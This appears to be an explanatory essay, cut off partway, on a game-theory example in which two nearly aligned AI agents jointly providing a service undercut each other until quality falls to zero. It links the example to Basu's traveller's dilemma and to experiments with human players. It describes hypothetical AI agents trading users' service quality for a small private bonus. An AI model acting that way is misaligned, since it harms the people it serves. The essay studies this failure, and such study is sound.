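# Joint production set by the weakest contributor: why nearly aligned agents can settle on poor quality

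## The game: two agents and a service as good as its weaker part

In some kinds of joint work, the result is only as good as the worst contribution. Suppose one AI agent transcribes recordings of medical consultations and another translates the transcripts for a doctor abroad. If either agent is careless, the doctor gets a poor record of the consultation, however careful the other agent is. Game theorists study this kind of work as a game, a situation in which what each party gets depends on the choices of all.

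*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), which proposes a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI agents, gives an example of joint work that goes badly even though the parties want almost exactly the same thing. Two agents each supply part of a service. Both want the service to be good, but each has a slight incentive to be the one that contributes less. The only stable outcome is the worst service they could provide.

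### Choices and payoffs

Each agent chooses a quality level for its own part, from 0 to a maximum of Q. The two levels are q₁ and q₂. Service quality is the lower of the two, q = min(q₁, q₂). The people who use the service care only about q, but they make no move in the game.

Each agent receives q too, and on top of it there is a lower-contributor bonus, ε (the Greek letter epsilon, which mathematicians usually keep for small quantities). Agent 1's payoff is

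- q + ε if its level is the lower one (q₁ < q₂),
- q + ε/2 if the levels are equal (q₁ = q₂),
- q if its level is the higher one (q₁ > q₂),

and agent 2's payoff follows the same rule with the roles exchanged. Conitzer and Oesterheld attach no story to the bonus. One could imagine an operator who gives a small credit to whichever program used less computing time. It is not a saving on effort, though: an agent that drops from 7 to 6 while the other stands at 5 gains nothing, because only the order of the two levels counts.

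The published example uses levels 0 to 7 and ε = 4. Agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 the column. Each cell lists agent 1's payoff first, then agent 2's.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
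| 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| 5 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 7, 7 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 |
| 6 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 5, 9 | 8, 8 | 10, 6 |
| 7 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 5, 9 | 6, 10 | 9, 9 |

In the bottom right corner, at (7,7), service quality is 7 and the agents split the bonus, so each receives 9. One row up, agent 1 chooses 6 and agent 2 chooses 7. Service quality drops to 6, agent 1 receives 6 + 4 = 10, and agent 2 receives 6 with no bonus. At (1,1), each agent receives 3. At (0,0), service quality is 0 and each agent receives 2, all from the bonus.

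### Best replies, equilibrium and dominance

A best reply is the choice that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other agent has chosen. If agent 2 chooses 7, agent 1's payoffs are in the last column. Read from the bottom up, they are 9, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 for levels 7 down to 0. The largest is 10, at level 6, so the best reply to 7 is 6. Choosing a level just below the other agent's is called undercutting, and here it gives agent 1 a payoff 1 higher than matching. If agent 2 chooses 0, agent 1 cannot undercut. It gets 2 by choosing 0 and nothing by choosing any higher level, so the best reply to 0 is 0.

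A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The pair (7,7) is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 10 instead of 9 by changing its choice. The pair (0,0) is one, because an agent that moved up alone would get 0 instead of 2. The definition doesn't require a good outcome, and both agents would be better off at any other pair of equal levels in the table.

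Conitzer and Oesterheld show that (0,0) is the only equilibrium of this game and, more strongly, that 0 is the only rationalizable level. A level is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other agent's choice, where that belief includes only choices the other agent could justify in the same way. Roughly, each level above 0 is ruled out in favor of a lower one, until only 0 remains.

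Dominance instead compares two of one player's choices across everything the other player might do. In *Dominant Strategies*, a lecture from their game theory course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that one choice strictly dominates another if its payoff is higher in every case. It weakly dominates if its payoff is never lower and is higher in at least one case. Level 6 weakly dominates level 7 because its payoff is 10 rather than 9 when the other player chooses 7, 8 rather than 6 when the other player chooses 6, and the same as level 7's when the other player chooses 5 or lower.

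No level in the full table strictly dominates another. But if the players can choose only levels 1 and 0, the four cells in the top left corner, then 0 strictly dominates 1, because it yields 4 rather than 3 against 1 and 2 rather than 0 against 0. Those four cells form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a prisoner's dilemma for most of the rest of their paper, with the same payoffs as this corner except that mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of 2.

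The difference between the two kinds of dominance matters because deleting strictly dominated choices never removes an equilibrium, whereas deleting weakly dominated ones may, according to lecture notes from LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux. This happens in the service game if the bonus is 2 instead of 4. Against 7, the levels 7 and 6 then both give a payoff of 8, so neither agent gains by leaving (7,7) and that pair is an equilibrium. But 6 still weakly dominates 7, and deleting 7 for that reason also deletes the best equilibrium.

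### How close the agents are to the shared objective

The agents are nearly aligned in the sense that each payoff equals service quality q plus 0, 2 or 4, so no payoff differs from q by more than ε. Each agent also prefers (7,7) to 60 of the other 63 cells. Two of the remaining cells give it the same payoff as (7,7), and one gives it a higher payoff.

The bonus of ε = 4 is not small beside a quality range of 7, so a reader who sees only the printed table could fairly doubt the phrase "almost perfectly aligned". Conitzer and Oesterheld note in a footnote that adding more quality levels can bring the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. If ε stays at 4, the bonus is a tenth of the range when the levels run up to 40, and a hundredth when they run up to 400. The only equilibrium is still 0, so the service loses its whole range of quality even as the ratio ε/Q approaches zero.

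Conitzer's undated lecture slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, give a version with a smaller ratio. The levels run from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. If both agents choose 100, each gets 111. If one chooses 90 and the other 100, the first gets 112 and the second gets 90. The bonus is therefore 22, a little over a fifth of the range. The example may well be somewhat older than the paper, since Conitzer gave a seminar with the same title as the slides in January 2022 (Conitzer, 2022, *New Directions in Cooperative AI*).

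*Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, describes a game in which the ratio is much smaller. Two players each name a sum of up to £1,000,000. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named more gives the other two pence. Their payoffs therefore never differ by more than four pence, though each could receive a million pounds. In the only equilibrium, both name £0.00. This game and the service game are both versions of the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994.

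The agents can lose a lot because the game has many levels. With only two, the closeness of their payoffs would limit the damage. If the two payoffs in each cell of a prisoner's dilemma differ by at most ε, a lone defector gets at most ε more than the player it exploits. The exploited player gets less than it would under mutual defection, and the lone defector gets more than it would under mutual cooperation. Each player therefore loses less than ε when both defect instead of cooperating. With many levels, small losses can add up beyond this limit. Between (7,7) and (0,0), each agent loses 7, nearly twice the bonus.

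An agent whose payoffs are close to the users' in every cell can also still disagree with them about which of two outcomes is better. If its payoff lies between q and q + 4, it can prefer the outcome that is worse for users when the two service qualities differ by less than 4, but never when they differ by more. Undercutting by one level changes service quality by only 1, so a bonus of 4 can reverse the agent's ranking.

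### A shared part and a contest over a fixed sum

Without the bonus, the two payoffs in each cell are equal, which makes this a common-interest game. The cell for 6 against 7 would be 6, 6 instead of 10, 6. Level 7 then weakly dominates every other level, because raising one's own level can never lower the minimum, so (7,7) is an equilibrium.

The bonus lays a second game over this one. Write b₁ and b₂ for what each agent gets of the bonus. Then

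u₁ = q + b₁, u₂ = q + b₂, and b₁ + b₂ = ε in every cell.

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. *From Optimality to Equilibrium* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2006) describes the players of such a game as having exactly opposed interests. In the contest for the bonus alone, level 0 weakly dominates every other level.

*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) credits Kalai and Kalai with the observation that every two-player game divides in exactly one way into a team game, in which both players always receive the same payoff, and a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The team part is half the sum of the two payoffs, and the zero-sum part is half their difference. In the service game, the team part is q + ε/2, and the zero-sum part is +ε/2 for the lower contributor, −ε/2 for the higher one and 0 in a tie. This is the earlier split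 with half the bonus moved to the shared part, so that split is more than a convenient way of writing the payoffs.

This split helps explain the undercut. When agent 1 moves from 7 to 6 while agent 2 stays at 7, the team part falls from 9 to 8 for both agents, but agent 1's zero-sum part rises from 0 to 2, so its total payoff rises from 9 to 10. Agent 2 loses 1 from the team part and 2 from the zero-sum part, so its total falls from 9 to 6.

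The team part varies by 7 across the table and the zero-sum part by 4, and only the team part matters to the users. Yet the combined game has the same equilibrium, (0,0), that the zero-sum part would have on its own. The agents' payoffs add up to 18 at (7,7) and to 4 at (0,0), so together they lose 14 by competing over a fixed total.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) places social interactions between two poles, common-interest games and zero-sum games. People who work on cooperation between AI systems call the games between these poles mixed-motive. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, they include virtually all interactions between humans. With many levels and a small bonus, the service game is about as close to the common-interest pole as a mixed-motive game can be, which is why its equilibrium is so unwelcome.

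### Two readings of the gap

Conitzer and Oesterheld mainly present the agents as slightly faulty. Humanity has a single objective, q, and each agent has learned or received it with a small error, the bonus. In a short December 2023 talk, also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer concluded from the game that "aligning individual AI systems is not enough". He described each agent's objective as very close to the real one but slightly different from the other agent's. He repeated the example in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (2024).

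Most of the lost quality comes from the difference between the agents' objectives. Suppose that both had the same wrong objective, say service quality plus 4 when agent 1 contributes less and plus 2 in a tie. If agent 1 contributed 6 and agent 2 contributed 7, both would receive 10, the highest payoff in any cell, and neither would have a reason to change its contribution. Users would lose one level of quality in that equilibrium, compared with all seven when each agent's objective has an error of the same size in that agent's favour.

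The same table also describes two agents with no error in them. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that each agent may be perfectly aligned with its own part of humanity, where the two parts have slightly conflicting aims. Two hospitals might each run one of the programs in the medical example, and each might like to be the one that spends less on the joint service. The bonus then benefits real people, but in equilibrium each group gets 2 when it could have had 9. Oesterheld seems to regard this kind of setting as the more important one. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), he said the most central problem of cooperative AI is the case where two human parties, such as companies or governments, each build their own AI system and the systems then interact. He added that a very capable agent can still end up in a bad equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that each agent respond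 well to its surroundings.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. In a delegation game, principals (people or organisations) leave their choices to agents. The paper shows that even if every agent fully shares its principal's aims and is fully capable of pursuing them, a game with two agents and two actions each can have only one equilibrium, which loses nearly the whole range of the principals' welfare. This loss remains possible even when the agents' preferences are also arbitrarily close to each other. On this reading, trying to make either agent more faithful to its own principal would not help, because both are already fully faithful.

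## Why the only equilibrium is the lowest quality

Whether the agents are slightly faulty or perfectly faithful to two different groups, a small calculation explains why they cannot settle on good quality. Suppose both stand at a level q above 0, and write δ (delta) for the quality step, the gap between one available level and the next. Each agent receives q + ε/2. If one of them moves down a step, service quality falls by δ, and the agent that moved collects the whole bonus instead of half of it. Its gain is

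(q − δ + ε) − (q + ε/2) = ε/2 − δ.

In the published table this is 4/2 − 1 = 1, the difference between 9 and 10. The gain doesn't depend on the level q, so it is the same at (1,1) as at (7,7). Moving down more than one step at once doesn't help, because each extra step lowers the agent's payoff by another δ and adds no bonus. An agent therefore undercuts a tie by exactly one step, and gains only if ε is greater than 2δ.

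The other agent loses the same step of quality and its half of the bonus, a total of 3 points in the table. Its half of the bonus goes to the undercutting agent, so the two agents together lose 2δ each time one of them undercuts a tie.

### From 7 to 0 in eight moves

Suppose the agents start at (7,7) and take turns, each choosing its best reply to the other's current level.

| Move | Levels afterwards | Mover's payoff | Other agent's payoff | Service quality |
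|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 drops to 6 | (6,7) | 9 → 10 | 9 → 6 | 6 |
| Agent 2 drops to 5 | (6,5) | 6 → 9 | 10 → 5 | 5 |
| Agent 1 drops to 4 | (4,5) | 5 → 8 | 9 → 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 drops to 3 | (4,3) | 4 → 7 | 8 → 3 | 3 |
| Agent 1 drops to 2 | (2,3) | 3 → 6 | 7 → 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2 drops to 1 | (2,1) | 2 → 5 | 6 → 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1 drops to 0 | (0,1) | 1 → 4 | 5 → 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 drops to 0 | (0,0) | 0 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 0 |

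Every move raises the payoff of the agent that makes it. Over the eight moves, these gains total 21 points, but the other agent's losses total 35, and each agent ends with 2 points instead of 9.

The slide is hardest to start, because the first move gains only 1 and most later ones gain 3. An agent at a tie already has half the bonus, so it gives up a step of quality to gain only the other half. An agent that has been undercut has no bonus to lose, so it gains ε − δ by dropping below the other.

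In the actual game, both agents choose once, at the same time. Whether learning programs would follow such a path depends on how they learn. But the table shows why no other pair of levels is an equilibrium. At a tie above 0, either agent gains by undercutting the other. At unequal levels, the agent at the higher level gains by dropping below the other, or by matching it if the other is already at 0.

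### Ruling out the levels one at a time

The agents might still choose their levels at random, or an agent that is unsure what the other will do might have a good reason to choose 7. Neither possibility changes the conclusion, because a best reply always lies below the highest level that the agent thinks the other might choose, unless that highest level is 0.

Let m be the highest level that agent 2 might choose. If agent 1 goes above m, it gets the same service quality as at m but loses half the bonus whenever agent 2 chooses m, so m is better than anything above it. But m − 1 is better still, because it gives agent 1 a payoff 1 higher than m does if agent 2 chooses m, 2 higher if agent 2 chooses m − 1, and the same if agent 2 chooses anything lower.

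Since agent 2 can't go above 7, agent 1's best reply is never 7. This is a stronger claim than that 6 weakly dominates 7. If agent 1 is sure that agent 2 will choose 5 or less, then 6 and 7 are equally good, so weak dominance doesn't rule out 7. But 7 still isn't a best reply, because some lower level is better than both.

According to *Epistemic Game Theory*, a handbook chapter on what players believe about one another, a choice is not a best reply to any belief exactly when some random mixture of other choices strictly dominates it. No single level strictly dominates 7, but a mixture does: 6 with probability 85%, and 4, 2 and 0 with probability 5% each. The mixture yields an average of 9.4 against 7, compared with 9 for level 7. It yields 5.15 against 5, compared with 5, and 0.1 against 0, compared with 0. It also yields more than level 7 against each of the other five levels.

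Once 7 is deleted for both agents, the highest level either might choose is 6, and the same reasoning rules out 6, then 5, and so on. In the last round only 0 and 1 remain, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the corner of the table. After seven rounds, only 0 is left. Each round removes only the top level, because every level below it is the best reply to the level just above.

This is the full version of rationalizability, which Bernheim and another economist, David Pearce, proposed independently in 1984. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rationalizability*, a textbook chapter, defines it by this repeated deletion of strictly dominated choices. The procedure also rules out equilibria with random play. In an equilibrium, every level that an agent chooses with any probability must be a best reply to what the other agent actually does, so it must survive every round of deletion, and only 0 does.

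*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) applies the same procedure to the traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 100, where it takes 98 rounds. It also states that the lowest pair of claims is the only correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a scheme in which a go-between privately recommends a choice to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. So an adviser that both agents trusted couldn't get them to raise quality above 0 through recommendations alone.

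### What each agent must believe about the other

Each round of deletion after the first requires another assumption about what the agents believe. To rule out 7, an agent only needs to be rational, meaning that it picks a best reply to whatever it believes. To rule out 6, it must also believe that the other agent is rational, since otherwise the other might choose 7. To rule out 5, it must also believe that the other agent believes the first is rational. Seven rounds require rationality and six such layers of belief.

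An agent with fewer layers of belief about the other's rationality can justify choosing a higher level. A rational agent with no opinion about the other's rationality rules out only level 7, the highest of the eight, and may choose anything from 0 to 6. With two layers of belief, it may still choose anything from 0 to 4. The game theorist Adam Brandenburger wrote, in a letter that appears in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory* (2007), that the players' rationality is "far from sufficient" to produce a Nash equilibrium.

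Textbooks often assume common knowledge of rationality instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* defines as an endless list: everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The service game needs much less, but the number of layers of belief it needs grows with the number of levels. If the levels run up to 400, choosing 0 takes 399 layers on top of rationality. In the million-pound game, with claims in whole pence, it takes almost a hundred million.

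These beliefs must also be certain, and a little doubt can change the answer. Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to choose 0, except that there is a probability p that agent 2 supplies 7 no matter what. If agent 1 chooses 0, its expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p). If it chooses 6, its expected payoff is 10p. Level 6 is better once p exceeds one quarter. For other games the threshold is

p = ε / (2(Q − δ) + ε).

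With a bonus of 4 and levels up to 400, this comes to about half of one percent. In the million-pound game, it is about one in fifty million.

Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018), in *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma*, point out that earlier attempts to justify high choices in that game all weaken a player's belief in the other's rationality. They note that if a player thinks the other is irrational, the deletions stop once the highest choice has been removed. The threshold above shows that a little doubt is enough when the range of choices is long. Doubt can easily make 6 a best reply, but it can never make 7 one.

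Extra levels leave (0,0) as the only equilibrium, but they make it less plausible that agents would reason their way there. *Epistemic Game Theory* treats common belief in rationality as a benchmark, comparable to perfect competition in economics, rather than a description of real players. It seems right to treat the seven rounds the same way. The game alone doesn't settle whether the assumption is more or less realistic for AI agents than for people, since that depends on how the agents reason and what they know about each other.

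### What happens with a smaller bonus

This argument assumes that ε is greater than 2δ. If it isn't, undercutting a tie no longer raises an agent's payoff, and every tie from (0,0) to (7,7) is an equilibrium. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) gives the matching threshold for the traveller's dilemma. With claims in whole dollars, the lowest claim is the only Nash equilibrium for every reward above 1. The lower claimant gains the reward and the higher one loses it, so ε corresponds to the gap between these two adjustments, which is twice the reward.

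An equilibrium at (7,7) doesn't guarantee that agents will end up there. Suppose an agent is sure that the other will choose either q or the level just below it, and gives q a probability p. Compared with moving down a step, staying at q gains δ − ε/2 if the other is at q, and loses ε/2 if the other is one level down. On average the advantage of staying is

p(δ − ε/2) − (1 − p)ε/2 = pδ − ε/2,

so the agent should stay only if p is at least ε/(2δ). The table shows what this means when the quality step is 1.

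| Bonus | Example | Equilibria in fixed levels | Confidence needed to stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε > 2δ | 4 | only (0,0) | 200%, which is impossible |
| ε = 2δ | 2 | every tie | 100% |
| δ < ε < 2δ | 1.5 | every tie | 75% |
| ε = δ | 1 | every tie | 50% |
| 0 < ε < δ | 0.5 | every tie | 25% |
| ε = 0 | 0 | every tie | none |

In game theory, one of two such equilibria risk-dominates the other if its choice is the better reply to a player who is equally likely to make either choice. When ε is between δ and 2δ, staying at q is the better choice only if the other agent is more likely than not to choose q, so each tie risk-dominates the tie one step above it. With a bonus of 1.5, (7,7) is an equilibrium and better for both agents than (6,6), but 6 is the safer choice for an agent that can't tell which of the two levels the other will pick.

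A lower level is safer here only when compared with the level directly above it. If the alternative is k steps down, the confidence needed to choose the higher level falls to ε/(2kδ), because a larger drop loses more quality for the same bonus. With a bonus of 1.5, level 6 is safer than 7, and 5 is safer than 6, but 7 is safer than 5 and needs only 37.5% confidence. Nervous agents could therefore move down one level at a time, even though none of them would want to drop several levels at once.

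Moro and colleagues use repeated weak dominance to take the traveller's dilemma from 100 down to 2, and their conclusion is correct for the standard game. But when the bonus is exactly 2δ, all eight ties are equilibria, and the same method still deletes every choice above 0, starting with 7, which removes the best equilibrium. Weak dominance therefore isn't enough to show that the lowest pair is the only equilibrium.

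Without a bonus, 7 is weakly dominant, but (0,0) is still an equilibrium because neither agent can improve the service by raising its own level alone. However, neither agent has a reason to choose 0, and either could move up without losing anything.

### The range and the step

The agents undercut when ε is large compared with a single quality step, δ, even if they look well aligned because ε is small compared with the whole range of quality, Q. Making ε smaller relative to Q does not by itself make it smaller relative to δ.

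| Game | ε/Q | ε/δ | Gain from undercutting a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 to 7, bonus 4 | 57% | 4 | 1 |
| Levels 0 to 400, bonus 4 | 1% | 4 | 1 |
| Conitzer's slides: levels 0 to 100 in tens, bonus 22 | 22% | 2.2 | 1 |
| Sums up to £1,000,000 in pence, gap of four pence | 0.000004% | 4 | 1 penny |

With levels up to 400, an agent at the top still gains exactly 1 by undercutting. The version in the slides is much closer to the threshold than the published table is. If Conitzer had chosen a bonus of 20 instead of 22, every tie would have been an equilibrium.

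There are two ways to add the extra quality levels that Conitzer and Oesterheld mention in their footnote. One is to extend the range and keep the step size the same, as in the second row. The other is to keep the range and divide it into smaller steps, which leaves ε/Q unchanged and makes undercutting more attractive, since each undercut lowers quality by less. The bonus can then be reduced too, as long as it stays larger than two steps.

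Both ways come down to counting steps. The lowest quality is the only equilibrium whenever

Q/δ > 2Q/ε,

that is, whenever the number of steps exceeds twice the range divided by the bonus. The published game has 7 steps and needs more than 3.5. If the bonus is one percent of the range, the game needs more than 200 steps, and if it is a tenth of a percent, more than 2,000. For any positive bonus, however small, a fine enough scale leaves only the lowest quality.

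Conversely, agents that are no better aligned by the usual measure than those in the published table can sustain the best service. If the range stays at 7 and the bonus at 4, but each agent can choose only 0 or 7, the ratio ε/Q is still 57%. An agent that leaves (7,7) then loses 7 points of quality to gain 2 points of bonus, so (7,7) is an equilibrium. It is also the safer of the two equilibria, because an agent needs only about 29% confidence that the other will choose 7 to do the same.

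An agent deciding whether to undercut weighs the bonus against only the one step of quality it would lose, because each undercut puts only that step at risk. The harm to users comes from the whole series of steps, which no agent ever chooses in a single decision.

This depends on the bonus staying fixed as the steps get smaller. If the extra payoff shrank in proportion to the step, say to 1.5δ, undercutting would never be worthwhile, no matter how fine the scale. Before applying the example to a real system, one would want to know whether the lower contributor gets a fixed reward or one that depends on how much lower its contribution is.

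### Continuous quality and a gradual bonus

Suppose each agent can choose any quality from 0 to 7, including fractions. An agent can then undercut by as little as it likes, so any positive bonus makes some undercut worthwhile. With ε = 0.01, an agent that undercuts a tie by 0.001 loses 0.001 in service quality and gains 0.005 from the bonus. Therefore, no tie above 0 can be an equilibrium. A pair of unequal levels can't be one either, because the higher agent gains by lowering its quality to match the other. The pair (0,0) is an equilibrium for the same reason as in the published table.

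Round-by-round deletion is harder to apply when quality levels need not be whole numbers. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will choose 7, it has no best reply, since 6.9 is worse than 6.99, which is worse than 6.999. *Epistemic Game Theory* also limits the equivalence between choices that are never best replies and strictly dominated choices to games where payoffs change continuously, and here an agent's payoff jumps at a tie. Using whole-number levels, as Conitzer and Oesterheld do, avoids both difficulties.

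The jump itself is a rather extreme assumption, since an agent that is lower by a hair collects the whole bonus. Suppose instead that the bonus comes in gradually over a margin w. An agent that is lower by a distance d, where d is at most w, receives

ε/2 + εd/(2w),

and the other agent receives the rest. At a tie each still gets half, and at a distance of w or more the lower agent gets everything. Undercutting a tie by d now gains εd/(2w) and costs d, so it pays only if ε is greater than 2w. The margin w has taken over the role of the quality step. If it does pay, an agent with room to do so undercuts by the full margin and gains ε/2 − w.

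With a bonus of 4 and a margin of 1, this gain is 1, as in the published table, and the lowest quality is again the only equilibrium in fixed levels. With the same bonus but a margin of 3, each point of undercutting brings in only two thirds of a point of bonus, so no agent undercuts and every tie is an equilibrium.

A gradual bonus can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose an operator awards the bonus to the agent that appears to have contributed less, but measures the difference with a random error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −w and w. An agent's chance of winning the bonus then rises steadily with its margin, and its expected bonus follows the formula above. More accurate measurement would make undercutting more tempting.

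When an agent's payoffs are close to the users', the size of their disagreement is limited, but it can still change steeply from one choice to the next, and it does when the margin is narrow.

### Every tie is nearly an equilibrium

Near alignment still guarantees that every tie is at least an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain more than a stated small amount by changing its own choice alone. At a tie above 0, an agent can gain at most ε/2 − δ, which is always less than half the bonus. So if we ignore gains of up to 1 point, every tie in the published game counts as an equilibrium.

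This tolerance becomes a smaller share of the payoff as the range of levels grows. With a bonus of 4 and levels up to 400, an agent at (400,400) receives 402 and could get 403 by undercutting. To stay, it has to pass up about a quarter of one percent of its payoff, and in the million-pound game it has to pass up one penny.

Small frictions could therefore keep quality from falling. An agent might lose slightly more than 1 point by changing its setting, or might not notice differences that small. It might be slightly averse to undercutting a partner, or be built to change a working arrangement only for a clear improvement. Any of these would be enough to make (7,7) stable in the published game. In the continuous game, a friction equal to half the bonus is always enough.

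*Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) loosens the definition by rank instead of by amount, letting a player settle for any of its k best choices against what the other player does. With k = 2, this is consistent with the high claims that people tend to make in the traveller's dilemma, but predicting which claims they will make takes a further theory. In the service game, 6 is the best choice against 7, and 7 ties with 5 for second. But rank depends on how finely the scale is divided. With steps of 0.1 and the same bonus of 4, nineteen levels are better than 7 against 7, although the best of them gains only 1.9 points.

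Frictions hold low ties in place just as well as high ones, so agents that start at (3,3) stay there. A friction strong enough to preserve a tie may also be too weak to stop quality from falling once the tie is broken. Suppose each agent loses 2 points whenever it changes its level. From (7,7), neither wants to move, because undercutting gains only 1 point. But if agent 1 slips to 6 by mistake, agent 2 can gain 3 points by dropping to 5, which more than makes up for the 2 it loses by moving. Agent 1 can then gain 3 by dropping to 4, and this continues until service quality reaches 0. To stop the slide after a slip, the penalty for moving would have to be at least ε − δ, which is 3 points here, whereas 1 point is enough to preserve a tie.

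## The traveller's dilemma and how people play it

People may overlook small gains, which would keep quality high. Economists have been able to check whether they do, because the service game has the same payoffs as Basu's traveller's dilemma, which thousands of people have played.

### The damaged antiques

Two travellers buy identical antiques on a remote island, and the airline damages both. The airline manager doesn't know what the antiques cost and expects both travellers to exaggerate, so he asks each of them separately to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, he pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, he treats the lower claim as the true price. The traveller who made it gets that amount plus $2 as a reward for honesty, and the other gets that amount minus $2 as a penalty. *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu's 2007 article in Scientific American,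 retells the story and calls the travellers Lucy and Pete. If Lucy claims $46 and Pete claims $100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

The reward and the penalty both equal R. Subtracting half the bonus, ε/2, from every payoff in the service game turns it into this one.

| Own choice | Service game | After subtracting ε/2 | Traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the other's | q + ε | q + ε/2 | lower claim + R |
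| Equal | q + ε/2 | q | the common claim |
| Higher than the other's | q | q − ε/2 | lower claim − R |

If R = ε/2, the last two columns are the same, with quality levels in place of claims. If an agent loses ε/2 whatever it does, its best replies don't change, so the equilibria don't change either.

Conitzer and Oesterheld's table fits the traveller's dilemma without the subtraction if each quality level plus 2 is read as a claim in dollars. The pair (7,7) becomes two claims of $9, which pay $9 each. Levels 6 and 7 become claims of $8 and $9, which pay 8 + 2 = 10 and 8 − 2 = 6 dollars. All 64 cells match, so the published example is Basu's game with claims capped at $9. Basu's full game is the service game with levels 0 to 98 and a bonus of 4, about 4% of the range.

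The stories differ in who gains from a bad outcome. The airline saves $196 when both travellers claim $2, but the users get nothing when both agents choose level 0.

### An argument that few people want to follow

If Lucy and Pete each reason that the other will undercut, their claims fall from $100 to $2, a dollar at a time. Two travellers who reason this way collect $2 each, while two who claimed $100 without thinking about it would have collected $100 each.

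Basu wanted the game to challenge the usual account of rational choice. Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013) quotes his 1994 paper: "All intuition seems to militate against all formal reasoning in the traveler's dilemma." He thinks the game is more puzzling than a prisoner's dilemma, where Lucy would have one choice that was better whatever Pete did. Here, if Pete claims 4 or more, she does better with some claim above 2. Her reason for claiming 2 therefore depends entirely on what she thinks Pete will do, and most people asked to imagine themselves in her place expect him to claim a large number.

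Basu accepts that altruism, social habits and faulty reasoning explain many of people's choices. But he doubts that many players would claim 2 even if they were ruthless and reasoned perfectly. Suppose Lucy expects a ruthless Pete to claim something from 90 to 99. Then she shouldn't claim 99, because 98 is at least as good against every number in that range. Pete can work this out as well, so 99 drops out of the range. The same reasoning then removes 98, and so on until the range is empty. Basu concludes that "the large numbers a ruthless player might choose" is not a well-defined set, and that players are reasoning from a premise that has no precise content.

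Basu writes that he would ignore the argument, claim perhaps 95, and expect his opponent to do something similar. He calls this a kind of meta-rationality, in which players have a good reason to reject the rational choice, and he admits that nobody knows how to formalise it. In a later comment in Scientific American, he blamed the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. He expects game theorists to give up this assumption, just as early set theorists stopped assuming that there was a set containing everything once they had traced several paradoxes to that idea.

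His argument about the range from 90 to 99 seems right, but it applies the familiar round-by-round deletion to a smaller set, so it restates the paradox instead of explaining it. A player who claims 95 and expects 95 in return also gives up little, since undercutting would gain only R − 1, or one dollar.

In a letter to Scientific American, Brandenburger replied that the theory of what players believe about each other often yields the intuitive choices Basu was looking for. On this view the logic is sound, but a rational person may lack the many layers of belief that claiming 2 requires. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why so many people make claims near the top of the range rather than in the middle.

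*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2023) splits the payoff table into a local game and a global one. Locally, with only the claims 99 and 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Globally, with only 2 and 100, a traveller who drops from 100 to 2 while the other stays at 100 gets $4 instead of $100, so two claims of 100 are an equilibrium. The argument for claiming 2 relies entirely on local comparisons. A traveller deciding roughly whether to aim high or low faces the global game, where aiming high is sensible if the other player is likely to do so too.

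David Wolpert of NASA's Ames Research Center and his colleagues propose that people adopt different personae in different circumstances, according to Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma*. A persona could help a player earn more. If Pete knew that Lucy always claims $100, he would claim $99, and Lucy would get $97 instead of the $2 she gets in equilibrium. But this only works if Pete knows her habit, and in most of the experiments the players were strangers who chose once.

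### What people do

In 1999 Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt published the best-known experiment, *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* Economics students at the University of Virginia received $6 for taking part, plus whatever they earned in the game. They were randomly paired in each of several rounds and made claims from 80 to 200 cents. The reward varied between groups, from 5 to 80 cents. Undercutting is profitable at all of these rewards, so the only equilibrium in every group was for both players to claim 80 cents.

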